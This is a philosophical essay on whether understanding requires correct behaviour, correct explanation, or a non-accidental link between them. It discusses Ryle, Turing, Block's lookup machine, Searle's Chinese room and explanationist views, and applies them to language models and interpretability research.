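# Can a system understand without integrated competence? Correct behaviour, correct explanation and the link between them

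## What is understanding, and what might show that a system has it?

Understanding is a grasp of how something works, why it is so, or how a concept applies. Philosophers distinguish it from merely holding true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises textbook facts and so knows a lot but understands very little. People who understand something can usually both do it and explain it, so teachers and examiners test for understanding by looking for correct performance, correct explanation, or both. It is disputed whether any of these is enough, and whether the explanation and the performance must also be connected by more than coincidence. Language models, which are computer programs that produce text, can solve problems and comment on their solutions, and they now provide real cases of a kind that philosophers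 once had to imagine.

Suppose a teacher asks a pupil to add 36 and 59, and the pupil writes 95. When the teacher asks how she got it, she says that 6 and 9 make 15, so she wrote the 5 and carried the 1, and then 3, 5 and 1 made 9. Her answer and her explanation are both correct. To decide whether she understands, we first have to say what she is supposed to understand.

### Why, what and how

One thing she might understand is why carrying works. A digit's value depends on its place, so 36 is 30 + 6 and 59 is 50 + 9. Adding 6 and 9 gives 15, which is 10 + 5. Adding that 10 to the other tens gives 30 + 50 + 10 = 90, and the remaining 5 brings the total to 95. The pupil mentions none of this in her reply, and she may know only that a small 1 goes at the top of the next column. Skemp (1976), writing for mathematics teachers, called knowing a rule in this way "instrumental understanding", or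 "rules without reasons", and contrasted it with "relational understanding", which is knowing both what to do and why. He added that until recently he would not have counted the instrumental kind as understanding at all.

Understanding why takes more than possession of the right sentence. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, describes a woman in a coffee shop whose knee jostles her table and spills her coffee. Someone who hears about it from a reliable witness knows that the jostling caused the spill. That person could still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Grimm does not claim that hearers are usually so helpless, only that they could be, and so the ability to answer such questions must come from some further cognitive work. For the pupil, a question of this type is what would happen if the 59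 became 53. (Nothing would need carrying, and the answer would be 89.)

Grimm similarly treats the understanding of a whole system, such as the New York subway, as a grasp of how its parts depend on one another. Epistemologists call this kind of understanding objectual. Baumberger argues in *Types of understanding* that objectual and explanatory understanding do not reduce to each other, and that neither is a form of knowledge.

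The pupil may also understand a concept, such as that of a sum, in which case she can tell where it applies. She would add to find the total when 36 marbles are put with 59, but not to find the temperature when water at 36 degrees is mixed with water at 59 degrees. This is close to what philosophers of language call linguistic understanding, our competence with words and their meanings. Both Grimm and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy set linguistic understanding aside as a separate subject. An argument about understanding why something happened may therefore not apply to understanding a concept, and this needs to be checked each time.

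Another kind of understanding is knowing how to do something. The pupil knows how to add, whatever else she lacks. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart holds that practical understanding requires skills, not just abilities. A skill belongs to a particular task, and people can learn it and have some control over its use. On this view, digestion would be an ability and long division would be a skill.

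Correct behaviour and correct explanation can occur separately. A pupil may add well without knowing why the method works, and a teacher who knows why may add carelessly. For this reason, Chen, Grimm and colleagues recommend in *Machine understanding* that every claim about a machine's understanding specify both the system and the target, since a system may understand one aspect of a domain and miss another.

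### Doing it, and two ways of explaining it

Behavioural competence is reliable success at the tasks of a domain, including new and varied ones. A single correct answer is poor evidence of it, because the pupil may remember the answer to 36 + 59 from yesterday. A competent pupil could also do other sums, add longer numbers, solve word problems, and find what must be added to 59 to make 95. She would also notice the mistake if a classmate added each column and wrote 8 and 15 side by side to get 815.

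Explanatory accuracy means giving explanations that are true and relevant. "You can add numbers in either order" is true, but it doesn't explain why we carry the 1 to the next column. Truth is the more disputed requirement. Someone who blames an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down, and few philosophers would disagree. But the philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose case the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, describes a young child who thinks that humans descended from apes. This is strictly false, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, yet the child seems to have some grasp of evolution. If Elgin is right, an explanation can be accurate enough for some understanding without being entirely accurate.

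Much of the dispute about machines depends on a further distinction, between domain explanation and self-explanation. A domain explanation explains the subject matter, such as why carrying works in addition. A self-explanation is an agent's account of how or why it did something on a given occasion. When the teacher asks "how?", she could be asking for either.

The pupil who said that she wrote the 5 and carried the 1 might actually have rounded 59 up to 60, added 36 to get 96, and taken 1 away. Her reply would then be correct as an account of how column addition gets to 95, but false as an account of what she did. If she believed it, perhaps because her class had been practising carrying, she would be confabulating, which means giving a sincere but invented account of her own behaviour.

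A second pupil has the opposite problem. He carried the 1 and correctly reports doing so. Asked the reason for carrying, he says that the 1 is a single one left over from the first column that has to go somewhere, when it is actually a ten. His domain explanation is wrong, but his self-explanation is faithful. In the literature on language models, faithfulness is the degree to which such a report describes what produced the behaviour.

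So the complaint that an agent "cannot explain what it is doing" may mean that it cannot explain the domain or that it cannot explain its own process, and the two need different checks. Anyone with a textbook can check a domain explanation. Checking a self-explanation requires some access to what went on in the agent, which is hard to get with a pupil and somewhat easier with a machine. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced internal mechanisms of a working language model, including those it uses to add two-digit numbers. It is also unclear how much self-explanation has to do with understanding a domain, since a mathematician who misremembers how she found a proof may still understand the theorem.

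### Four candidate criteria

With these terms the possible answers can be set side by side.

| Criterion | An agent understands if it | A pupil who meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour alone | succeeds reliably at the tasks of the domain | gets every kind of sum right and can say nothing about why |
| Explanation alone | gives true and relevant explanations | explains place value well and gets many sums wrong |
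| Both (the conjunction criterion) | does both of these | adds by rounding, and has separately learnt a speech about carrying by heart |
| Both, with a non-accidental link | does both, and something in the agent secures the match | carries because she knows that ten ones make a ten, and says so |

An agent that meets the last criterion meets all the others, and one that meets the conjunction criterion meets the first two. Neither the behaviour criterion nor the explanation criterion implies the other. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can understand without being able to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to an ability to articulate reasons, while Grimm allows for inarticulate understanding.

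The last two rows differ in whether the pupil's sums would go wrong if her explanation did. If the speech that the rounding pupil has memorised contained a mistake, her sums would come out as before. Her explanation fits column addition and her answers are right, but nothing in her makes them match, so this is an accidental connection. If the other pupil came to believe that the carried 1 was worth only one, her written sums would go wrong along with her explanation. An agent has integrated competence when its abilities to perform, explain, predict and correct errors draw on the same basis in this way, or guide one another. Theories differ on whether a shared basis, a causal influence or something more demanding secures the match.

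Each criterion that mentions explanation has two versions, one for domain explanation and one for self-explanation, which require different links between explanation and behaviour. For domain explanation, the knowledge the agent expresses must have some influence on how it acts. An agent's explanation of its own act must reflect what produced that act.

"Accident" here differs from another kind of luck that epistemologists discuss. In a case of Jonathan Kvanvig's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads a history book full of errors, and her dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks that this reader can understand the history, while Duncan Pritchard and others think that understanding cannot arise from that sort of luck. They disagree about whether understanding depends on how the reader acquired her beliefs. The last row of the table concerns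 the relation between two things already in the agent. If a pupil learnt about place value through a lucky misreading, what she learnt could still govern both her sums and what she says about them.

### Evidence and constitution

Any of the four criteria can be read as an account of what understanding consists in, so that a system that meets it thereby understands, or as evidence from which one can reasonably infer understanding. A fever, for example, is good evidence of an infection, but it is not what an infection consists in.

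Chen and colleagues observe that people who test AI systems often leave it unclear which of the two they mean, and they use two invented programs to show why this matters. Both programs predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a table of actual measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance from gravitational acceleration and time, using *d* = ½*gt*². The formula ignores air friction, so EQUATION gets 76% of the test items right, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. Two scientists could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply. A scientist who thinks the score is at least part of what understanding is would pick LOOK-UP, while one who treats the score as indirect evidence about what is inside the program would pick EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

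More testing would narrow the gap but not close it. LOOK-UP returns nothing for a time that is missing from its table, while EQUATION still gives a prediction. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in performance can therefore also favour EQUATION over LOOK-UP, as long as performance includes how a system handles new cases. Chen and colleagues call views of this type ability-based. They call a view model-based if it holds that understanding consists in internal representations or procedures.

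A criterion can fail as an account of what understanding is and still be useful as evidence of it. For example, one convincing case of a reciter, who gives perfect explanations but understands nothing, is enough to refute the claim that understanding consists in explaining. Explanation can still be good evidence of understanding if reciters are rare among the people one is likely to examine. To challenge that claim, one would need to know how often one occurs without the other, and in whom. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe how we ordinarily presume that a person who explains a thing well can also predict, diagnose and control it. They consider this inference largely reliable for humans but risky for language models. The bar examination raises the same worry. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, could score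 in the top 10%, but that a score which reflects experience and general ability in a law graduate might reflect neither in a machine.

Something can also be constitutive of understanding, that is, part of what understanding is, without being a useful sign of it. A non-accidental link between explanation and action might be like this. A teacher who has only a number and some words in front of her would have to infer the link from something else. The feeling of understanding seems a poor candidate for a constitutive part. Henk de Regt, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with distinguishing the feeling from genuine understanding, argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

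Evidence about an agent's internal states can also fail to show that it understands. Chen and colleagues imagine a future study finding that a person's brain encodes information corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation, even though the person often misapplies the law. Most of us would hesitate to say that this person understands it. An internal state that plays no causal role seems to be the wrong sort of thing to constitute understanding.

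### What a language model does

A language model computes, from a piece of text, a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so it produces both the answer "95" and a paragraph about carrying one token at a time. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Those steps become part of the text from which the model computes everything that follows, much as a column of figures on paper helps a pupil work out the next line. The steps also read like a self-explanation, but only testing can show how faithfully they describe the way the model reached its answer.

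Researchers can examine a model's computation as well as the text it produces. A model contains long lists of numbers, and particular patterns in them, called features, correspond to recognisable contents such as a place or a disease. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation. Queloz and Beckmann describe a circuit of 28 neurons in a model called Llama-3.1-8B, which is used both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Finding a pattern does not show that the model uses it, so researchers strengthen or suppress the pattern and check whether the output changes.

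In one such experiment, which Queloz and Beckmann take from the work of Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku read a description of a woman thirty weeks pregnant with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and had to name one further symptom to ask about. Its leading answer was visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy disorder preeclampsia. When the experimenters suppressed the model's internal feature for preeclampsia, the leading answer became decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts. The change shows that the feature had contributed causally to the first answer. Whether such a causal role amounts to understanding is a further question, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, accept that these findings must be combined with a theory of what understanding is before they count against the view that models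 are mere imitators.

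## Is correct behaviour enough for understanding?

Success at the tasks of a domain is the easiest of the four criteria to check, and examiners and employers mostly rely on it. In the 1940s and 1950s, a mathematician and two philosophers argued that we should look for thought and understanding in what people do rather than in some further event inside them. Their arguments still make up most of the case that correct behaviour is enough.

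### The case for behaviour

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

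The part of the paper most relevant to understanding is Turing's reply to Professor Jefferson, who had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing pointed out that examiners already use a version of his game, the viva voce or oral examination, to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his imagined viva, the examiner asks a sonnet-writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The candidate says that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. A machine that only played a recording of the sonnet would fail at the first question. Turing thought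 that if a machine could keep up such answers, Jefferson would have little reason to call it an easy contrivance. Anyone who still insisted on feelings would have equally little reason to credit other people with thought, since we never feel their feelings either.

The candidate in Turing's oral examination does well partly by explaining his choice of words. Because the behaviour being tested includes explanation, the examination is a stronger test than doing sums correctly without explaining them.

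Much of what people understand, though, shows in their work rather than in what they say. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that doing something intelligently is doing one thing in a certain manner, rather than first thinking and then acting. He compared it to dancing gracefully, which adds no extra movements to the dance, and to the tidiness of a room, which is not an extra piece of furniture. A pupil who adds carefully keeps the columns straight and rechecks an answer that seems too big. Her care lies in working this way, and she need not run an inner commentary on her sums.

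Ryle would not have considered a run of perfect performances enough for understanding. Drill can teach a circus seal to do complicated tricks and army recruits to slope arms, but neither has to use any intelligence to perform. When the recruits are trained to shoot and read maps, they learn what mistakes are and how to avoid or correct them. To tell training from drill, we would have to see what someone does when things go wrong.

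In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considered what happens when someone suddenly understands. One person writes the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another watches and exclaims "Now I can go on!" Perhaps the formula *n*² + *n* − 1 occurred to him, or he noticed that the differences were 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he just thought "That's easy" and wrote 41. None of these seems to be the understanding itself, because the formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. Wittgenstein concluded that the circumstances justify him in saying that he understands, for example that he has learnt algebra and has used such formulas before. His exclamation is more like a signal than a description of a mental state, and we judge whether he was right to give it by what he goes on to write. If he gets stuck at the next number, we might say, depending on the case, that he never could go on or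 that he could at first but no longer can.

Wittgenstein made a similar point about learning to read. When a beginner makes roughly the right sound at one word, the teacher says it was an accident. After the pupil has got many more words right, the teacher says he can read. It makes no sense to ask which word he read first, because the change was in his behaviour over time. Wittgenstein questioned how we could be sure that a connection must have formed in the pupil's brain at some moment, when we know so little about the brain. But he allowed that we could say a machine that turns marks into sounds, as a pianola does, read only after someone had wired certain parts together. An argument based on how we use "understands" for people may therefore not apply to machines, whose insides we can inspect.

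On ability accounts, to understand a thing is to be able to do certain things with it. These accounts fit the way people withdraw claims to understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a student who says that she thought she understood a subject, but that her recent grade suggests otherwise. She takes her poor performance to show that she never understood it, even though she felt she did. But an ability theorist has to say which abilities count, and explaining may be among them. Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding* (2024), argues both that scientific understanding is an ability and that it cannot be separated from scientific explanation. An ability account supports the behaviour criterion only if someone who cannot explain could still have all the required abilities.

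### A machine that looks up its replies

These arguments make it hard to see how a system could do everything an understanding person does and still not understand. Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people, but the example applies equally well to understanding.

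Block first strengthened the view he wanted to refute, that being intelligent is the same as passing Turing's test. On that view, intelligence depends on how gullible the judges are. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removed the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that we can define a "sensible" reply without begging the question. He also replaced the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, since an intelligent person might be paralysed or have reasons to act stupid. On the resulting "neo-Turing Test conception", intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in words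 to any sequence of remarks.

The opposing doctrine, which Block called psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal information processing that produces it. If psychologism is true, one system could be intelligent and another not, even if both behaved identically and would have done so whatever people had said to them.

To show this, Block imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine how his Aunt Bertha would answer. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on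 until the hour is up. The machine has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent according to the neo-Turing Test conception. Block thought that it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of.

The machine would also pass Turing's viva. If the interrogator asked why we carry the 1, it would give a correct explanation of place value, because the programmers would have written one. So the example is a problem for the conjunction criterion as well as the behaviour criterion.

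Block expected two objections. The first was that he was giving "intelligent" a new meaning by making it depend on internal processing. He answered with the case of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. We would stop thinking Jones a genius as soon as we found out, so we already accept, in our ordinary use of the word, that performance can mislead us. The second objection was that psychologism is a prejudice in favour of minds like ours. Block agreed that it would be chauvinist to deny intelligence to Martians who behaved like us just because they processed information differently. But his argument rules out only some kinds of processing, and allows that many others would be enough for intelligence.

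Block thought the machine was unintelligent because its processing was so elementary, not because it copied its programmers. If a cosmic accident had produced the same machine with the same list, it would have no clever programmers to copy and would be just as unintelligent. He admitted that he could not say what richer processing would have to be like, but compared himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it counts paper clips as alive, which one can do without having a better definition.

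Block extended his argument from a typing machine to a robot to answer the objection that typing is too little behaviour for a fair test. He argued that an intelligent being could have eyes that delivered pictures made of a finite number of black and white dots. Only a finite number of picture sequences would then be possible in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each. A robot with such a list would act as sensibly as a person in every situation but would be no more intelligent than the typing machine.

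### How large would the table be?

The natural defence is that no such machine could exist, because real competence covers an unlimited range of new cases, while a table like LOOK-UP's table of falls covers only what someone has put into it. Addition shows how quickly such a table grows. A table of every sum of two two-digit numbers needs 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries, and one for two twenty-digit numbers needs about 8 × 10³⁹. A pupil who knows the hundred sums of single digits and how to carry can do any of these sums with enough paper and time.

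For conversation, Block used an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these also make sense. An hour of typing might produce 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the commonly estimated 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe.

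The programmers could save space by storing a tree with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator says 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree still ends in (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. By the interrogator's sixth sentence, less than seven minutes into the hour, it would already need 10⁹⁰ branches, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Block argued that these figures don't defeat his counterexample, because the neo-Turing Test conception is a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible. People don't have unlimited competence either. Few of us could keep up a conversation test for ninety years, and nobody could for five hundred.

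Defenders can reply that death and boredom are irrelevant, because we *would* go on indefinitely if we had unlimited memory and nothing interrupted us. Block thought that this was probably right and that it supported his own view. To state the idealisation, we have to separate a person's language mechanisms from her memory and motives and ask what those mechanisms could do alone, which requires a theory about what is inside her. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that we count only systems that respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work, as each sentence of the conversation multiplies the size of the table. This also adds a condition on the processing, however small, and so is inconsistent with the claim that behaviour is enough.

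Block also doubted that the condition was the right one. If it requires a system to avoid explosion altogether, people may fail it, because our own methods may only postpone the explosion for long enough. If postponing it is sufficient, a lookup machine might do that too. He also described a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and moves a robot accordingly. Nothing explodes, because the computer solves the same equations over and over, but he thought it would not be doing philosophy when it mimicked you doing philosophy. He conceded that he had only sketched the argument for this. The example is less convincing than the lookup machine, because such a detailed simulation would contain something corresponding to every step of your thinking, which makes it much less clear that nothing in it thinks.

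Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), also rejects the argument against the definition. He holds that the lookup machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. For this to be true, the behaviour must have some fault that the programmers could not repair by adding entries. Ignorance of current events is not enough, as Block had noted, because the programmers could choose to imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years. Such a fault is even harder to find in the version with a robot body.

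I think Block's replies show that understanding can't be defined as behaviour, but they do little to show that behaviour isn't evidence of it. The size of the table even supports treating behaviour as evidence. If nothing in our universe could hold the table, then a system that copes with long and unforeseen questioning must use a method that needs less storage, as the pupil does when she carries. How much we can infer depends on how searching the questions are. Most people misread things and get bored, and Block suggested that a fairly small number of stored trees combined with Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well as they do. A language model such as Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the 10¹⁵ entries that Block's tree needs for its first reply alone, so it cannot be a table of that kind. It could still answer familiar questions from memory and use shortcuts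 for others, and only unfamiliar questions would reveal this.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued without relying on an enormous table that correct behaviour isn't enough for understanding. He discussed programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers "no", although the story doesn't say whether he did.

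Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English (the program). The rules tell him which symbols to return in response to those he is given, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the symbols he returns answers. With practice and good enough rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's and as good as his answers to questions about English stories. Yet he understands only the English stories. Since he has done everything the program does, Searle concludes that running a program is not sufficient for understanding.

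The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion from a broad one. The narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but could not make it really understand, so the Turing test is inadequate. The broad conclusion is that human minds are not computational systems. Only the narrow conclusion bears on whether correct behaviour is enough for understanding.

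The best-known objection is the systems reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, its supporters grant that the man doesn't understand the story, but they say he is only one part of a system that does, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does the calculations in his head, so that he can even leave the room. Searle argues that the man then contains the whole system but still understands no Chinese, so the system doesn't either.

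That last step is doubtful. A man's heart is a pump and is wholly inside him, but the man is not a pump. Similarly, something inside him might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle considered a version of this, in which the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He answered that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He complained that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with more is that it passes the Turing test, and the adequacy of that test is in dispute. This is a fair complaint, but Searle's own description of the Chinese subsystem also assumes an answer. Both sides agree on the output, so neither can use it to show whether the subsystem understands.

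A defender of behaviour can also say that the man who memorises the rules doesn't behave much like a speaker of Chinese. He answers questions about the story, but if someone asked him in Chinese to pass the salt, he would reply without passing it. He also could not say in English what he had just said in Chinese. On this view, his competence is narrow and unconnected to his other abilities, so the case does not show what would follow if the competence were complete. Block's robot is a better example of complete competence, since its programmers would have included actions such as passing the salt.

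One can accept Block's argument without accepting Searle's. Block thinks that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, and that the others lack intelligence because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours. Searle thinks that no purely formal program is enough for understanding, however rich its processing.

### Does someone who understands have to be able to explain?

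If correct behaviour is not enough for understanding, an obvious further requirement is the ability to explain, but this would exclude anyone who understands and cannot explain. Ryle thought that such people were common, and his best-known argument is against the idea that intelligent action has to come from thinking about rules or reasons.

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent guides it by intelligently considering some proposition, such as a rule.
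2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do well or badly. A chess player may call to mind a maxim that doesn't fit the position.
3. By the supposition, then, her considering is intelligent only if she guides it by an earlier act of intelligent considering.
4. That earlier act needs another before it, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could get through such a series, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

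Ryle compared this to money. If nobody possessed any, nobody could get any on loan.

Ryle found a second regress between considering a rule and applying it. A weak chess player might memorise every maxim a strong player knows and still play badly, because he cannot see which maxim fits or how to follow it. Giving him another maxim about when to use the others only repeats the problem. Ryle took a parallel case from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher gets him to accept a further premise, that if these premises are true then the conclusion is true, but he still doesn't see it. He lacks the ability to draw an inference, and no further premise will supply it.

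Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, illustrates the regress with instructions for using a screwdriver. To follow them, one must know what a screw is and how to apply an instruction, and if that also required instructions, there would be no end to them. He concludes that people can exercise at least some skills without guidance from instructions. The argument can establish little more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle used "knowledge-that" to mean considering rules or instructions in order to guide one's actions, and his regress is not an argument against the view that inner states of grasping propositions distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behaviour. Such a state might guide someone who never stops to consider it.

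So the regress shows that people can act intelligently without rehearsing an explanation first, but not that they could understand what they are doing if they were *unable* to explain it. A pupil may think only about digits while she adds and still explain place value well when her teacher asks.

Ryle mentions a clever cook who has never considered any general propositions about cooking, and he says that experts in many disciplines can show what they know but cannot tell it. Suppose that such a cook makes mayonnaise. She adds the oil slowly, slows down further when the sauce begins to look greasy, and rescues a split batch by starting again with a fresh yolk. She clearly knows how to make it, and she seems to have some grasp of what depends on what, although she could not say that substances in the yolk keep the oil dispersed in tiny drops. She might teach badly, on Ryle's account, because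 giving advice also takes the abilities to abstract, to express and to impress. If she lacks only those abilities, her inability to explain is weak evidence about how well she understands cooking. Having no idea what to do when the yolks were larger than usual would be stronger evidence that her understanding was limited.

Animals that cannot speak raise the question more sharply. A dog might learn to open a gate by pushing up the latch with its nose. If someone then fits a latch that has to go down, the dog might keep pushing up, or it might look at the new latch and try pushing down. Grimm's test for understanding why the coffee spilled was whether a person could say what would have happened if things had been different. A dog that tries pushing down gives something like an answer by acting. Whether it understands latches is debatable, but requiring speech would rule that out without considering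 what the dog did.

Dennett uses the phrase "competence without comprehension" for successful behaviour in a system that doesn't understand why it succeeds. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, which gets it more food from its foster parents, but it needs no idea of why this works because natural selection has supplied the competence. Dennett sees the same thing in Turing's work on computing, which showed that a machine could do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thinks comprehension is itself made up of many simple competences, rather than being a separate ingredient that produces them, so his phrase doesn't imply that behaviour is never enough for understanding. On his view, the cuckoo doesn't understand what it is doing because it lacks further abilities, such as changing its behaviour when pushing out eggs would no longer help.

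Philosophers of science have debated a related question, whether scientists can understand a phenomenon without having an explanation of it. Peter Lipton thought they could. He identified understanding with the benefits that explanations bring, such as knowledge of causes or of why something must be so, and argued that people can get these benefits in other ways. For example, Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the night sky. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, may see how this happens as the Earth overtakes Mars on the inside, but be unable to put it into words. Lipton took an explanation to be something one can state, so on his view this person understands the motion without having an explanation of it.

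Another of Lipton's examples is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavy things fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. This is a contradiction, so the stones must fall at the same rate. Lipton held that we can see from the argument why this has to be so, but not what makes it so.

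Michael Strevens replied that there is no scientific understanding without explanation. On what he calls the simple view, someone understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. He adds that the psychology of grasping is important and not trivial. If grasping does not require putting something into words, the person at the orrery is no counterexample, because she has grasped the explanation of the backward motion. Galileo's argument is harder to reconcile with the simple view. A defender could say that it gives us an excellent reason to believe that the stones fall together, but that understanding why they do requires more.

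Much of this dispute depends on whether an explanation is something people say or a set of facts they can grasp without putting them into words. Lipton needs the first reading for the orrery, so that the person who watched it understands although she has no explanation. Strevens needs the second, on which she may have an explanation that she cannot express. Neither reading supports making the ability to give an explanation a condition of understanding. We could test whether she grasped why Jupiter seems to move backwards by handing her the orrery and asking her to show where the planets would be when this happens.

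## Is a correct explanation enough for understanding?

A cook may understand something about mayonnaise without being able to say why it holds together. Many philosophers have thought that a person who can say why thereby understands it. Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, calls them explanationists and counts Carl Hempel, Wesley Salmon and Kareem Khalifa among them. They hold that to understand why planes fly is to know a correct explanation of why they fly.

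Khalifa divides this knowledge into three parts, which *EMU and inference* (Newman 2014) sets out to criticise them. Suppose a house burned down because of faulty wiring. On this account, someone understands why if she knows that the wiring was faulty, that the house burned down, and how the first is linked to the second. Theories of explanation differ about the link. Hempel thought that the event must follow from laws of nature and the conditions at the time, while Salmon thought that an explanation must describe the event's causes. Khalifa intends his claim to hold whichever of them is right.

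Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, defends the simpler view that someone understands why something is so if and only if she knows why it is so. She leaves open whether this always involves knowing an explanation.

These views are right that understanding requires knowing an explanation, not just imagining one. Kelp imagines a woman who invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from pygmy elephants at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can correct small errors in the story and draw conclusions from it. Even if the story is true by chance, she understands no more about elephants than she did before she invented it.

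Ordinary speech also connects understanding with knowledge. "Jane understands why the drug works, but she doesn't know why it works" sounds like a contradiction, and Sliwa argues that it is one. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, replies that it sounds wrong only because speakers assume knowing and understanding are the same. But even if Sliwa is right, the example shows only that people who understand why also know why, and someone might still know why without understanding.

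### Knowing the answer on someone else's authority

Duncan Pritchard gives the standard example of someone who has a correct explanation but doesn't understand it. A parent tells a young child that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child believes it on good authority, so she knows why the house burned down. But she has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. She couldn't say whether the fire would have started with the electricity switched off, or whether the frayed cord on the toaster is dangerous. In *Knowledge and understanding*, Pritchard holds that people can know the cause of something without understanding it. He treats understanding as a cognitive achievement, roughly a success that someone owes to her own abilities, whereas the child owes her success mostly to her parent.

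One might object that the child has hardly explained anything, since all she has is one short sentence. A student who recites a proof has much more. Asked why the sum of two odd numbers is always even, he writes them as 2*m* + 1 and 2*n* + 1, adds them to get 2(*m* + *n* + 1), and points out that this is twice a whole number. His proof is complete. But if he has learnt it by heart, he may have no idea what happens with three odd numbers, or why he needs two letters. (With only one letter, the proof would cover only an odd number added to itself.)

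Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* that virtually all philosophers agree that someone can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for example by rote learning. In earlier work, Khalifa replied to such cases by saying that understanding comes in degrees. On this view, a student who recites an explanation understands a little, and would understand more if he knew further details or better explanations.

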